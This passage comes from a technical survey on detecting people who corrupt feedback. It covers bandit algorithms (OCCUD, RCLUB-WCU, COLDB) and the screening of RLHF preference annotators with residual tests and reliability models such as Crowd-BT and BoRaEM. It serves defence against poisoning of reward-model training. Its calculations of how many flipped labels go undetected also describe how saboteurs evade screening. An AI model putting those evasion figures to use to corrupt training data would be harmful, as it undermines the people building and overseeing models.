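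The second half of this argument fails under the printed rule unless α₁ is small enough. Wang's thesis repeats the rule, although the last step of its proof uses a cutoff with only shrinking terms and no αC. The printed rule is probably a mistake. Anyone implementing the algorithm should divide αC by the growing denominator, as the error bound does.

### How OCCUD compares a user with the group

OCCUD keeps a second estimate for each user, θ̃ᵢ, from unweighted ridge regression. It compares this with θ̂_V, the weighted estimate for the user's whole group V.

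The test uses each member's unweighted estimate because the weights would hide the effect of false feedback. For example, suppose there is a single feature that always equals 1, a penalty of 1 and no noise. A group's true preference is 0.6, and one member reports −0.6 in 20 of 100 visits and 0.6 in the rest. That member's unweighted estimate is (80 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.6)/101, or about 0.36. If the group's estimate is close to 0.6, the two estimates differ by about 0.24.

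Noise can produce a gap as well, so OCCUD flags a user only if

‖θ̃ᵢ − θ̂_V‖ > A + B

with

A = (√(d ln(1 + nᵢ/(λd)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ) / √(λmin(M̃ᵢ) + λ)

B = (√(d ln(1 + n_V/(λd)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ + αC) / √(λmin(M_V))

A is an upper limit on the error in a normal user's own estimate. The long square root in its numerator accounts for noise and grows slowly with the number of observations nᵢ. √λ accounts for the ridge penalty. M̃ᵢ is the user's unweighted data matrix, so the denominator grows as the user gives feedback on more varied items. A has no αC term because a normal user's record contains no corruption.

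B bounds the error in the group's estimate in the same way, using the number of observations from the whole group, n_V, and the group's weighted data matrix, M_V, which already includes the ridge penalty. B must include αC because corrupted members contribute to the group's estimate.

If the groups are right, a normal user has the same true vector as their group. One estimate is within A of that vector and the other is within B, so the two estimates can't be more than A + B apart unless one of the error limits fails.

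OCCUD makes a new list of flagged users in every round, so a user who gave false feedback early on can drop off the list as that feedback becomes a smaller share of their record. RCLUB-WCU doesn't act on the list and keeps flagged users' records in the group's estimate.

The test also depends on the user sharing a group with other users. A user who differs so much from the others that RCLUB-WCU deletes all of their links becomes a group of one. OCCUD then compares that user's unweighted estimate with a weighted estimate from the same feedback, and if most of that feedback is false, both estimates can be wrong in the same way. The theory avoids this case by assuming enough data and little enough corruption for every corrupted user to stay in the right group.

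### The threshold in numbers

This example uses 50 features, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01. Each observation adds at most 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues of M̃ᵢ, and the smallest of the 50 eigenvalues can't exceed their average, so after n observations it is at most n/50. This gives a lower limit for A. The table also shows the corresponding limit for B in a group of 100 equally active users, under the favorable assumption that every observation has full weight.

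| Observations per user | A, at least | B, at least | Threshold, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 3,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

A user who reverses every reward turns θ into −θ, which moves the true vector by at most 2. Even that shift is far below the threshold at 1,000 observations and still below it at 3,000.

A user who reverses only some of their feedback shifts the estimate less. If they reverse a share p of it, on the same mix of items as everyone else, the estimate shifts by at most about 2p. To reach a threshold of 1.1 after 20,000 observations, they would have to reverse more than half of their feedback. Reversing 10% shifts the estimate by at most 0.2, and A alone stays above 0.2 until the user has given more than 650,000 observations. False feedback that all concerns one feature can shift the estimate more, because there is little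 honest feedback on that feature to dilute it.

The threshold is so high mainly because there are 50 features. With 5 features, the limit on A after 1,000 observations would fall from 3.0 to 0.5. Accepting more false alarms by raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 would lower the limit only from 2.99 to 2.95.

The table overstates the test's sensitivity because it assumes full weights. Suppose the designer follows the advice for an unknown budget and sets C to √T, which is 1,000 in a run of a million rounds. Then α is about 0.008, and so is the weight of a user's first observation if the item's feature vector has length 1. If the items vary evenly in all directions, 1,000 observations from each of 100 users add only about 17 to the smallest eigenvalue of M_V, instead of 2,000. B rises from 0.6 to about 6.8, so the weights that protect the group's estimate from corruption also make the test much less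 sensitive.

### A guarantee about false accusations

Wang and colleagues prove that any user OCCUD flags after a starting time T₀ is corrupted with probability at least 1 − 5δ, which is 95% when δ = 0.01.

The proof shows that, for a fixed normal user, the gap stays below the threshold with probability at least 1 − 5δ. It doesn't cover corrupted users, so the theorem would hold even for a test that never flags anyone. To guarantee a flag, the corruption would have to shift the user's estimate by more than twice the threshold, since the other errors could offset up to A + B of that shift.

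The 95% also applies to each user separately, so it is not the share of flagged users who are corrupted. If each of 900 normal users has up to a 5% chance of being flagged, the test could wrongly flag as many as 45 of them on average. If it caught only five corrupted users, nine out of ten flagged users could be normal.

Replacing δ with δ/u in the proof's error limits, as in the grouping proof, would make the limits cover all the users at once. For 1,000 users, this would raise A after 1,000 observations only from 2.99 to 3.11.

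### When the guarantee begins

T₀ is the time by which RCLUB-WCU has probably grouped every user correctly. It grows in proportion to the number of users, and some of its terms grow with C/γ², so more corruption and more similar groups both lengthen the wait. Another term is

(64u/λ̃²) × ln(8d/(λ̃²δ))

where λ̃ is a lower limit on the variety of the items that the algorithm actually recommends. Variety among the items on offer isn't enough, because the algorithm favors those it expects the user to like. The proof allows for the possibility that it always picks the least informative of the K items on offer, which makes λ̃ very small when K is large.

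Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits*, criticise this part of the theory and list RCLUB-WCU among the affected algorithms. They put λ̃ at order 1/d^(2K+1). With d = 50 features and K = 20 items to choose from, 1/λ̃ exceeds 10⁶⁹, and T₀ grows with the square of 1/λ̃.

λ̃ is at most 1/d, or 0.02 with 50 features. Even at this most favorable value, with 1,000 users and δ = 0.01, the term above comes to about 2.9 billion rounds, or 2.9 million visits per user. Wang and colleagues' experiments ran for one million rounds in total, so the theorem doesn't cover any of their detection results.

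Li and colleagues attribute the problem to how the algorithm chooses items, because a strategy built to maximize reward explores too little to estimate each user's preferences precisely. They add an opening phase in which the algorithm only explores, which removes the dependence on K but requires the designer to know a lower bound on the gap between groups. Their model assumes uncorrupted feedback, so they leave open whether this would work for OCCUD.

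### Experiments with simulated flips

Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on one synthetic dataset and three datasets of real ratings or reviews. The synthetic dataset has 1,000 users in 10 equal groups, and 100 randomly chosen users are corrupted. The system recommended one of 20 randomly drawn items in each round.

For the first 20,000 of the 1,000,000 rounds, every corrupted user gave reversed rewards (−xᵀθ plus noise instead of xᵀθ plus noise). After that, they behaved normally. Each user visited about 1,000 times, so a corrupted user gave about 20 false rewards.

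The MovieLens film ratings have no labels for bad users, so the researchers chose 10% of the users to treat as corrupted. For Amazon, they labelled reviewers as corrupted if less than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as normal if more than 80% were. The Yelp data already had labels for normal and corrupted users. On all three datasets, the researchers derived 50-dimensional preference and item vectors from the real ratings, then simulated the false feedback with the same early flips. OCCUD therefore had to find these simulated flips rather than fake reviews that people had written.

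The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random corrupted user above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The baseline, GCUD, compares each user's weighted estimate with the group's and selects the users with the largest gaps. The researchers gave GCUD the true percentage of corrupted users, which a real system wouldn't know. The visit and flip counts in the table follow from the number of users and the assumption that users arrive uniformly.

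| Dataset | Users | Corrupted users | Visits per user | Flips per corrupted user | OCCUD AUC at 200,000 rounds | OCCUD AUC at the end | GCUD AUC at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.599 | 0.855 | 0.502 |
| MovieLens | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.492 |
| Amazon | 1,400 | 49 | 714 | 14 | 0.639 | 0.840 | 0.518 |
| Yelp | 2,000 | 618 | 500 | 10 | 0.452 | 0.628 | 0.510 |

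GCUD did no better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to its reliance on weighted estimates. The timing of the flips supports their explanation, because each corrupted user's false rewards were among that user's first, and the first rewards receive the lowest weights.

OCCUD did much worse on Yelp than on the other datasets. Yelp had the fewest visits per user and twice as many groups as the others, and 31% of its users were corrupted, which is hardly a small fraction. Because these factors all changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

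Wang and colleagues note that OCCUD's AUC on Amazon and Yelp is similar to that of recent offline fraud detectors. The comparison is weak evidence about real fraud because the false feedback in OCCUD's tests was simulated.

They also varied the length of the flipping phase from 1,000 to 100,000 rounds, but reported only regret for those runs. They did not measure how detection changes with the amount of corruption.

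### An AUC without a stated score

OCCUD either flags a user or doesn't, but calculating AUC requires a ranking. Neither the paper nor Wang's thesis, which reports the same results, explains how the researchers got a ranking from the flags.

They may have computed the AUC directly from the flags, counting ties as half. The AUC is then the average of the share of corrupted users who are flagged and the share of normal users who are not. A value of 0.855 could mean either that the test flagged 71 of the 100 corrupted users and no normal users, or that it flagged all 100 corrupted users and 261 of the 900 normal users.

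The threshold makes this reading doubtful. In the synthetic data, one of the 50 features is constant and accounts for half of each item's squared length, which leaves less variation for the other 49. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, A is therefore at least 4.1 after 1,000 visits, while twenty flips in those visits shift a user's estimate by about 0.04. Right after the twentieth flip, when all of a corrupted user's feedback so far is false, the shift is at most 2, but A is then about 6.1. At these settings the printed rule would flag almost nobody, so its AUC would be close to 0.5.

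The researchers must therefore have used much looser settings or ranked the users by a continuous score, such as the size of the gap. The paper doesn't report λ, δ, α or the value of C for the experiments. If they ranked users by the gap, the results are evidence that the gap is related to corruption, but not that the threshold is set correctly.

On the synthetic data, AUC rose over time from 0.599 to 0.855, even though the flips shrank from about 10% of a corrupted user's record to 2%. Better grouping may explain the rise. While several groups are still merged, a user's distance from the pooled estimate depends mostly on which group they belong to, so corruption can stand out only after the groups separate. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation. A run with the true groups supplied from the start would show how much of the AUC comes from the flips.

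## Can the test be run on pairwise preference labels?

OCCUD requires users who return numbers and a system that chooses what to show them. A preference dataset has neither, and no published work appears to have run OCCUD's test on a real one. To try it, a developer would have to adapt the grouping step, the error limits and the comparison between a person and their group. A simpler statistic avoids most of that work and shows how many labels per person are needed for screening.

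### What changes when people choose instead of rating

A preference label shows only which of two answers won, while a numerical reward shows how much a user liked an item. If sound annotators pick the better answer 70% of the time, someone who reverses every label still picks it 30% of the time, so a single label is weak evidence of reversal. The test must also use maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model instead of ridge regression, and the error bounds grow by a factor of roughly 1/κ, the same factor that made RCDB's bound so large.

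With pairwise labels, each item is the difference between two answers' features, so anything the answers share cancels out, including the prompt. If both answers are equally polite, the label carries no information about how much the annotator values politeness. The test therefore needs variety within each pair, which can be scarce. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%.

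The learner also no longer picks the questions. This removes the problem Li and colleagues found in OCCUD's theory, that an algorithm built to maximize reward explores too little. But when annotators write their own prompts, each person labels a different mix of topics, and a reward model that is poor on one topic will give misleading results for annotators who often choose that topic.

Finally, the data are fixed, so a developer can test every annotator once with ordinary statistics and refit the model as often as the available compute allows. OCCUD's threshold is more conservative because it has to hold in every round as data accumulate.

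### Grouping people by their choices

*Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts the grouping step to binary choices. Its algorithm for linear rewards, COLDB, forms groups by deleting links, as RCLUB-WCU does, but uses penalized maximum likelihood to estimate the preference vectors of groups and individuals from their choices. It shows the answer with the highest predicted score next to a second answer, which it picks for a high score and for being unlike the first answer and the pairs the group has already compared.

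COLDB deletes the link between users i and j if their vectors are more than f(nᵢ) + f(nⱼ) apart, where n is a user's number of choices and

f(n) = (√(λ/κ) + √(2 ln(u/δ) + d ln(1 + 4nκ/(dλ)))) / (κ√(2λ̃n))

As before, u is the number of users, d the number of features, λ the ridge penalty, δ the accepted chance of error and λ̃ a lower limit on the variety of the items shown. The denominator grows with √n, much faster than the numerator, so this cutoff shrinks towards zero, unlike the one in the printed rule for RCLUB-WCU.

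COLDB makes the same assumptions as RCLUB-WCU about groups, user arrivals and items. Up to logarithmic factors, the main term in its regret bound is d√(mT)/κ for m groups, which is 1/κ times the corresponding term for numerical rewards. A second algorithm, CONDB, replaces the linear model with a neural network.

In a simulation with 200 users, 20 features and 20 options per round, COLDB had much lower regret than a separate dueling bandit for each user, and it did better with two groups of users than with five. It also had lower regret on MovieLens ratings with 200 users in five groups. Regret measures how well the algorithm chose options, so these results don't measure how accurately it grouped users.

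The theory's cutoff is too large for annotation data. The simulation has 200 users and 20 features. At that size, with λ = 1, δ = 0.01, preference vectors of length 1 and a largest score gap of 2, two users with exactly opposite tastes would each have to make about 260,000 choices before the rule could separate them, even at the most favorable λ̃ (1/d). A working system would need a much smaller cutoff, chosen by experiment.

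COLDB groups users by their pairwise choices but doesn't account for corrupted users. RCDB, the algorithm of Di and colleagues, tolerates flipped labels but fits one reward function to all of them, without distinguishing between users. Wang's thesis covers corrupted users and grouping by choices in separate chapters. To combine them, someone would have to account for corruption in COLDB's error bounds and prove that the algorithm still groups users correctly.

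### One number per annotator

OCCUD needs so many observations because it estimates a whole preference vector for each person. To find out only whether someone disagrees with the reward model too often, a developer can estimate a single number instead.

For each pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer it favors, so p is at least 0.5. Let y be 1 if the annotator picked that answer and 0 if not. The residual is y − p. The test adds up an annotator's residuals and divides by the standard deviation that the model implies:

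z = Σ(y − p) / √(Σ p(1 − p))

We define y relative to the answer the model scores higher, rather than the answer on the left, because a saboteur's positive and negative residuals would otherwise cancel when the order is shuffled.

Suppose an annotator labels 60 hard pairs with p = 0.6 and 40 easier ones with p = 0.85. The model predicts 36 + 34 = 70 agreements, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.24 + 40 × 0.1275), or about 4.4. If the annotator agrees only 55 times, z is −15/4.4, or about −3.4.

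For one person chosen in advance, that would be strong evidence. In a screen of 500 people, some sound annotators will have low values by luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the developer can set each person's chance of a false alarm at 0.05/500, or 0.01%, which puts the cutoff at z = −3.72. The annotator in the example would not be flagged, but someone with 53 agreements would be.

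A high positive z is also informative. The set-up in the Seed1.5-VL report would allow an annotator to accept every ranking that a reward model proposes, and so agree with it 100% of the time. If sound annotators agree with the model 70% of the time, this annotator's z would pass +3.72 after 33 labels.

### How many labels the test needs

Let p now be the share of pairs on which sound annotators agree with the model, and q the share for the suspect. To catch the suspect 80% of the time in a screen of 500 people, the test needs about

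n = ((3.72√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) / (p − q))²

labels from that person. The 3.72 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% detection rate. For a random clicker with p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the fraction is 2.125/0.2, or about 10.6, and its square is 113.

| Behavior | If sound annotators agree 60% | If they agree 70% | If they agree 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses every label | 125 | 28 | 10 |
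| Clicks at random | 500 | 113 | 41 |
| Flips one label in five | 3,140 | 700 | 250 |
| Flips one label in ten | 12,500 | 2,760 | 960 |

These figures come from a normal approximation, which slightly underestimates the number of labels needed when records are short. For the full reverser, an exact binomial calculation gives 31 labels instead of 28.

Halving the share of flipped labels roughly quadruples the number of labels the residual test needs from each person. In the synthetic OCCUD experiment, corrupted users falsified about 2% of their feedback. At that rate, with 70% agreement, the test would need about 68,000 labels per person.

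The 70% figure is close to the 72.6% rate at which the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, but the two measure different things. If every pair is equally hard and each labeler picks the better answer with probability p, two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 72.6% when p is about 84%. Under these assumptions, a perfect reward model would agree with a sound labeler about 84% of the time, more often than two labelers agree with each other. Real reward models make mistakes, which lower their agreement with labelers.

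A developer can also reduce the number of labels needed by assigning easier pairs. If sound annotators agree with the model on 90% of pairs, a person who flips one label in five agrees on 74%. By an exact calculation, the test then needs about 105 labels instead of 700.

### When the fault is in the model

The test treats the reward model's probabilities as correct. Suppose the model is slightly overconfident and predicts 73% agreement where sound annotators manage 70%. Every annotator's z then drifts downwards as their record grows. If 500 sound annotators had 113 labels each, the test would wrongly flag about one of them. At 700 labels each it would flag about 15, and at 3,000 nearly half of the annotators. More labels make the problem worse because they average out the random errors without reducing the model's error.

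Anthropic measured this kind of error in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted the rate of human agreement very well. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, which would make every annotator look a little better than they are and hide some bad ones. A model that is well calibrated on average can also be poorly calibrated on the topics one annotator labels. A developer can correct part of the error by subtracting other annotators' typical residual on similar prompts from that annotator's residual.

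Methods that estimate annotators' reliability during training depend on the model in the same way. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *RE-PO* that their method recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

Training the model on the suspect's own labels makes the test less likely to flag them. If four annotators label each pair and the model predicts their average vote, the suspect's vote makes up a quarter of that prediction. Their residuals are then three quarters as large as they would be if the model averaged only the other three votes, so the test needs about 1.8 times as many labels (1/0.75²). With one annotator per pair, a model that memorizes the data predicts every label correctly, and the test flags nobody. Anthropic typically trained its reward models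 for a single pass over the data, which limits memorization but doesn't rule it out.

The remedy is to score each person with a model that wasn't trained on their labels. Training a separate model for every annotator would take a lot of compute, so a developer can instead divide the annotators into ten sets, train ten models that each leave out one set, and use each model to score the people it left out. This removes the influence of a person's own labels, but it doesn't remove the influence of accomplices in the other nine sets or fix calibration.

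Honest annotators also differ in how often they agree with any model. If their true agreement rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 70%, a test that assumes exactly 70% for everyone would wrongly flag about 56 of 500 people with 700 labels each. The developer could instead measure the spread and flag only people far outside it. Even with unlimited data, keeping the same limit on false alarms would then put the cutoff about 19 points below the average, and the test would more likely than not miss a person who flips fewer than about 46% of their labels.

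A spread of 5 points may be too low. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) estimated each MultiPref annotator's reliability from how often they gave the inferred true label. Most scores were between 0.5 and 0.8, and the mean was 0.646. Some of that spread is estimation error, and the lowest scores came mainly from annotators who gave very few labels.

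### What existing datasets offer

To run the test, a developer needs an identifier for each annotator and enough labels from each one. It also helps when annotators label the same pairs, because the developer can then compare their answers directly, without relying on a reward model to generalize from other prompts.

PRISM identifies its annotators but has few comparisons from each. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to talk to language models and rate the answers, and attached a pseudonymous ID to every rating. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset has no planned overlap between annotators. Kirk and colleagues sought out contested subjects and gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so agreement among honest annotators is probably low. Ratings can be converted into rankings, though ratings on a 100-point scale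 are noisy. Participants rated up to four answers in the opening turn, which gives up to six pairs, and each later turn gives one pair. Each person therefore contributes at most about 45 pairs, but pairs from the same four ratings are not independent evidence.

MultiPref has both annotator identifiers and overlap between annotators. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) reports that Ai2 recruited the annotators through Prolific. Annotators could declare a tie, and the residual test would have to discard those labels.

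In Nvidia's first *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), contractors scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used about 1,000 annotators, up from 200, and had up to five of them rate each sample, so a developer can compare the scores that the same people gave to two answers. For the newest set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged directly which answer was better and by how much.

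In Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, annotators pick the best of four answers. Their comparison with other datasets also gives the figures for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) and the median for PRISM. The averages in the table are the number of labels divided by the number of annotators.

| Dataset | Annotators | Choices per annotator | Overlap | Annotator identities |
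|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | About 1,470 on average | One annotator per prompt | Not released |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | One annotator per prompt | Pseudonymous IDs |
| MultiPref | 227 | 184 on average | Four labels per pair | IDs released |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | 35 to 59 on average | Three to five per pair | Not released |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | About 19 on average, after filtering | Three to five per pair, three kept | Unclear |
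| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | At least ten people on 2,582 prompts | Labels separated by annotator |

At 70% agreement, the typical PRISM participant gave too few labels for the test to detect even someone who reversed every label. Community Alignment has more annotators, so the test needs a stricter cutoff, which raises the requirement to 34 labels for a full reverser and 137 for a random clicker. The median annotator gave 67, enough to detect only the reverser. These calculations assume choices between two answers. A choice among four may carry more evidence, because a random clicker would match the model's favorite only a quarter of the time.

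MultiPref is the most suitable of the six public datasets. With 227 people to screen, the test needs about 104 labels from a random clicker to catch them, and the average annotator has 184. Someone with 184 labels who flipped one in five would have only a 14% chance of being caught. They would have to flip about 37% for that chance to reach 80%. Since 184 is an average, people with much shorter records could flip an even larger share without being caught.

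HH has the longest records per annotator, but it has no public annotator identifiers, so only Anthropic could run this test. If the 20 or so most prolific workers gave 80% of the full dataset's labels, as they had when Anthropic checked their writing, each gave about 6,800 on average. That would be enough to detect someone who flipped 6% of their labels, provided that the model was well calibrated and honest annotators did not differ from one another.

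Another problem with the HelpSteer datasets is that filtering has already removed much of the evidence. For HelpSteer2, the developers kept the three annotations that agreed most, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and excluded about half of all annotations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also kept the three most similar preferences per sample and dropped samples where even those three were far apart. A saboteur's labels would often be among those discarded, so the saboteur would look better in the published data than they were. Agreement in the HelpSteer3-Preference data is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 where 1 is perfect, partly because of this filtering.

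Since HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as an annotator. This gave six artificial annotators with reliability scores from 0.479 to 0.699. They acknowledge that these are not real identities. Their training method still improved most benchmark results, so the positions may be useful for weighting labels. However, they cannot identify individual annotators because each position combines the work of many people.

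### Thousands of features

The bandit methods assume a short list of known features. A modern reward model represents an answer with thousands of numbers taken from inside a language model. Most annotators give far fewer labels than that, so their labels provide no evidence about many directions in the feature space.

OCCUD's allowance for error in the user's own estimate is about 14.7 with numerical rewards, 184 observations, 4,096 features, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01. The largest possible distance between two preference vectors is 2, so the test could not flag anyone. Cutting the features to 20 lowers the allowance to 2.6 at best, which is still too high, and cutting them to five lowers it to about 1.0. Binary choices would raise these figures. Under COLDB's cutoff, using ten times as many features requires roughly a hundred times as many choices per person, even if the items are as varied as possible.

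The residual test avoids this problem because the reward model learns the features from everyone's labels. Each annotator's own labels are needed only to estimate one number, their total disagreement. But that total can be the same for a person who disagrees a little on everything and one who disagrees completely on a single subject.

Kirk and colleagues turned each opening prompt in PRISM into 768 numbers, then reduced these to 20 with UMAP, a method that keeps similar texts close together. They sorted 70% of the prompts into 22 topics, and the other 30% fitted none. The UMAP coordinates would be a poor basis for a linear reward model because UMAP distorts the original space nonlinearly. The prompt is also the same for both answers, so its features cancel out of the comparison. Grouping an annotator's residuals by topic could still be useful.

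Suppose a saboteur reverses every label on one topic that makes up a tenth of their work. Overall, 10% of their labels are flipped, and a test on all of their work needs about 2,760 labels to detect them. If the developer instead tests 500 people on each of ten topics, the 5,000 tests require a stricter cutoff of −4.26, but 35 labels on the affected topic are enough. The saboteur would produce those 35 after about 350 labels in total, roughly an eighth as many as the overall test needs.

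The saving depends on having the right categories. If the saboteur promotes one company, and that company's products account for only a fifth of the pairs in a "business" topic, the test needs about 870 labels on that topic, or 8,700 in total. Summaries of the answers have the same weakness. *HelpSteer*'s five attributes would reduce each comparison to five differences, few enough to estimate for an annotator with many labels, but none describes religious or political outlook. An annotator who consistently preferred answers with traditional values would therefore appear to disagree at random.

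## How do models that estimate each annotator's reliability compare?

A corruption budget limits the number of false labels but doesn't model individual annotators. Crowdsourcing researchers usually give each annotator a reliability parameter and estimate it together with the items' scores. This can make even a saboteur's labels useful. If an annotator reverses every label, their estimated parameter is negative, and the model treats each of their labels as evidence for the other answer.

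### Confusion matrices

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates without knowing the correct labels. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true label. Huang and colleagues apply it to preference data with three labels: first response better, second response better, or tie. Each of the table's three rows adds up to 1, so each annotator has six free parameters. An annotator who avoids choosing between responses has high entries in the "tie" column.

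The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It first uses the current matrices and everyone's labels for a pair to calculate the probability that each possible answer is the true one. It then re-estimates each annotator's matrix by counting their labels, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. An annotator who is right 95% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B. The odds in favor of A are 19 × (2/3)², or about 8.4 to 1. The model's estimate of the chance that A is better is therefore 89%, although most of the annotators picked B.

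This method needs several labels per pair because each pair has its own unknown true answer, and a single label is not enough to tell whether the annotator was right. It therefore works on MultiPref but not on PRISM, where no two participants judged the same pair.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested related models on six crowdsourced datasets of images, music and text with known answers. The models estimated annotators' ability without using those answers, and on five datasets their estimates closely matched estimates made with the answers. Dawid and Skene's model did well on photographs of similar-looking animals, where people confuse particular species, but the best methods usually performed similarly. Unlike many preference comparisons, all six tasks have a right answer.

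### Two formulas for an unreliable annotator

*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) adds annotator reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting model, Crowd-BT, gives each item a single score. Every comparison involving an item therefore helps to show which annotators judged it well, even if they labelled different pairs.

Let Δ be the score of A minus the score of B, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) be the usual Bradley–Terry probability. Crowd-BT gives each annotator a chance q of reporting the preference that the Bradley–Terry model produces, and otherwise the annotator reports the opposite:

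P(A preferred to B) = q σ(Δ) + (1 − q) σ(−Δ)

Other models multiply the score gap by a signed factor β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(βΔ)

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses both as standard baselines. The table shows how often four kinds of annotator pick the better answer under each formula.

| Annotator | Parameters | Gap of 1, using q | Gap of 1, using β | Gap of 4, using q | Gap of 4, using β |
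|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | q = 1, β = 1 | 73% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Random | q = 0.5, β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | q = 0, β = −1 | 27% | 27% | 2% | 2% |
| Careless | q = 0.8, β = 0.57 | 64% | 64% | 79% | 91% |

The formulas agree exactly on the first three annotators. They differ on the careless one, except at a gap of 1, where the parameters make them match. This annotator still makes many mistakes on easy pairs under Crowd-BT, like someone who sometimes clicks without reading, whereas the mistakes become rare under the signed formula as the pairs get easier. The two versions of the effort model in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* differ in the same way.

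The choice also affects how much damage an occasional false label does. Suppose an annotator flips one label in ten, and one of their labels favors the worse answer at a gap of 4. In plain Bradley–Terry training, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.98. Under Crowd-BT with q = 0.9, it is 0.12, because the label is much more likely to be a flip than a sincere choice. Under the signed formula, with β set to match this annotator's accuracy at a gap of 1, it is 0.74. Crowd-BT therefore protects better against scattered flips on easy pairs.

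Neither formula accounts for someone who always clicks left. If the developer shuffles the answers, that person's choices look random. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) adds a term for this case. Under its model, an annotator compares the items with some probability and otherwise responds to irrelevant features such as position on the screen.

Chen and colleagues also let the algorithm choose which annotator labels each pair, and they describe the problem in bandit terms. The algorithm uses pairs with well-established answers to test the annotators and uncertain pairs to improve the ranking. On real data, their method reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the total labelling cost.

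### BoRaEM's alternating updates

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the signed formula with an algorithm called BoRaEM. The likelihood is hard to maximize directly because it depends on the product of two unknowns, reliability and score gap. BoRaEM repeatedly replaces it with a simpler function that has an exact solution for either unknown when the other is fixed:

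1. For each comparison, multiply the annotator's current β by the winner's score minus the loser's. Call the result η and compute κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η), which is 1/4 when η is 0 and shrinks as η moves away from 0.
2. Set each annotator's β to Σd / (2Σκd²), where d is the winner's current score minus the loser's and the sums cover that annotator's comparisons.
3. Update all the scores by solving a set of linear equations in which each comparison has weight β²κ.
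4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle, then return to step 1.

Suppose an annotator compares ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and picks the better item seven times. The d values sum to 7 − 3 = 4. Starting from β = 0, the first update gives 4/(2 × 10 × 0.25) = 0.8. If the scores stay fixed, the next update gives 0.842, and later ones settle at ln(7/3), or about 0.847. Someone who picked the better item three times would end at −0.847. Someone who picked it five times would end at 0, and their comparisons would have no weight in step 3.

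Shejole and colleagues prove that, with enough data, steps 2 and 3 end close to the best solution of the simplified problem. Over the whole run, the likelihood never falls and the algorithm approaches a stationary point, which may not be the most likely solution or the true one.

"Enough data" means that the number of comparisons is on the order of the number of annotators times the number of items. By that measure, ignoring constants, their larger real dataset would need about 37 million comparisons, but it has 250,249. The theorem also assumes that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even at the largest possible gap, 0.2, a perfect annotator would pick the better item only 55% of the time.

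In that dataset, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. BoRaEM put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.17% for Crowd-BT and 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which may explain why reliability parameters added so little. On a smaller dataset about the reading difficulty of passages, Crowd-BT did best at 70.0%, with BoRaEM at 69.6% and plain Bradley–Terry at 68.0%. BoRaEM's clearest advantage was speed, since it took about 7 seconds on the faces dataset, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

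The differences grew when the researchers added simulated bad workers to the face data. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side and some reversed their answers. As the bad workers' share rose to 44.4%, still a minority, BoRaEM and two other models with signed factors held up best. Crowd-BT came next, and plain Bradley–Terry fell sharply.

In fully synthetic data, the researchers drew each worker's β uniformly between −1 and 1, so about half of the workers tended to prefer the worse item. Models with reliability parameters still did well, but those without them did badly. Every method got worse when the researchers spread 25,000 comparisons over more workers, reducing each worker's share from 50 to about three, and Crowd-BT declined much faster than BoRaEM.

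### Why reliable annotators must outweigh reversed ones

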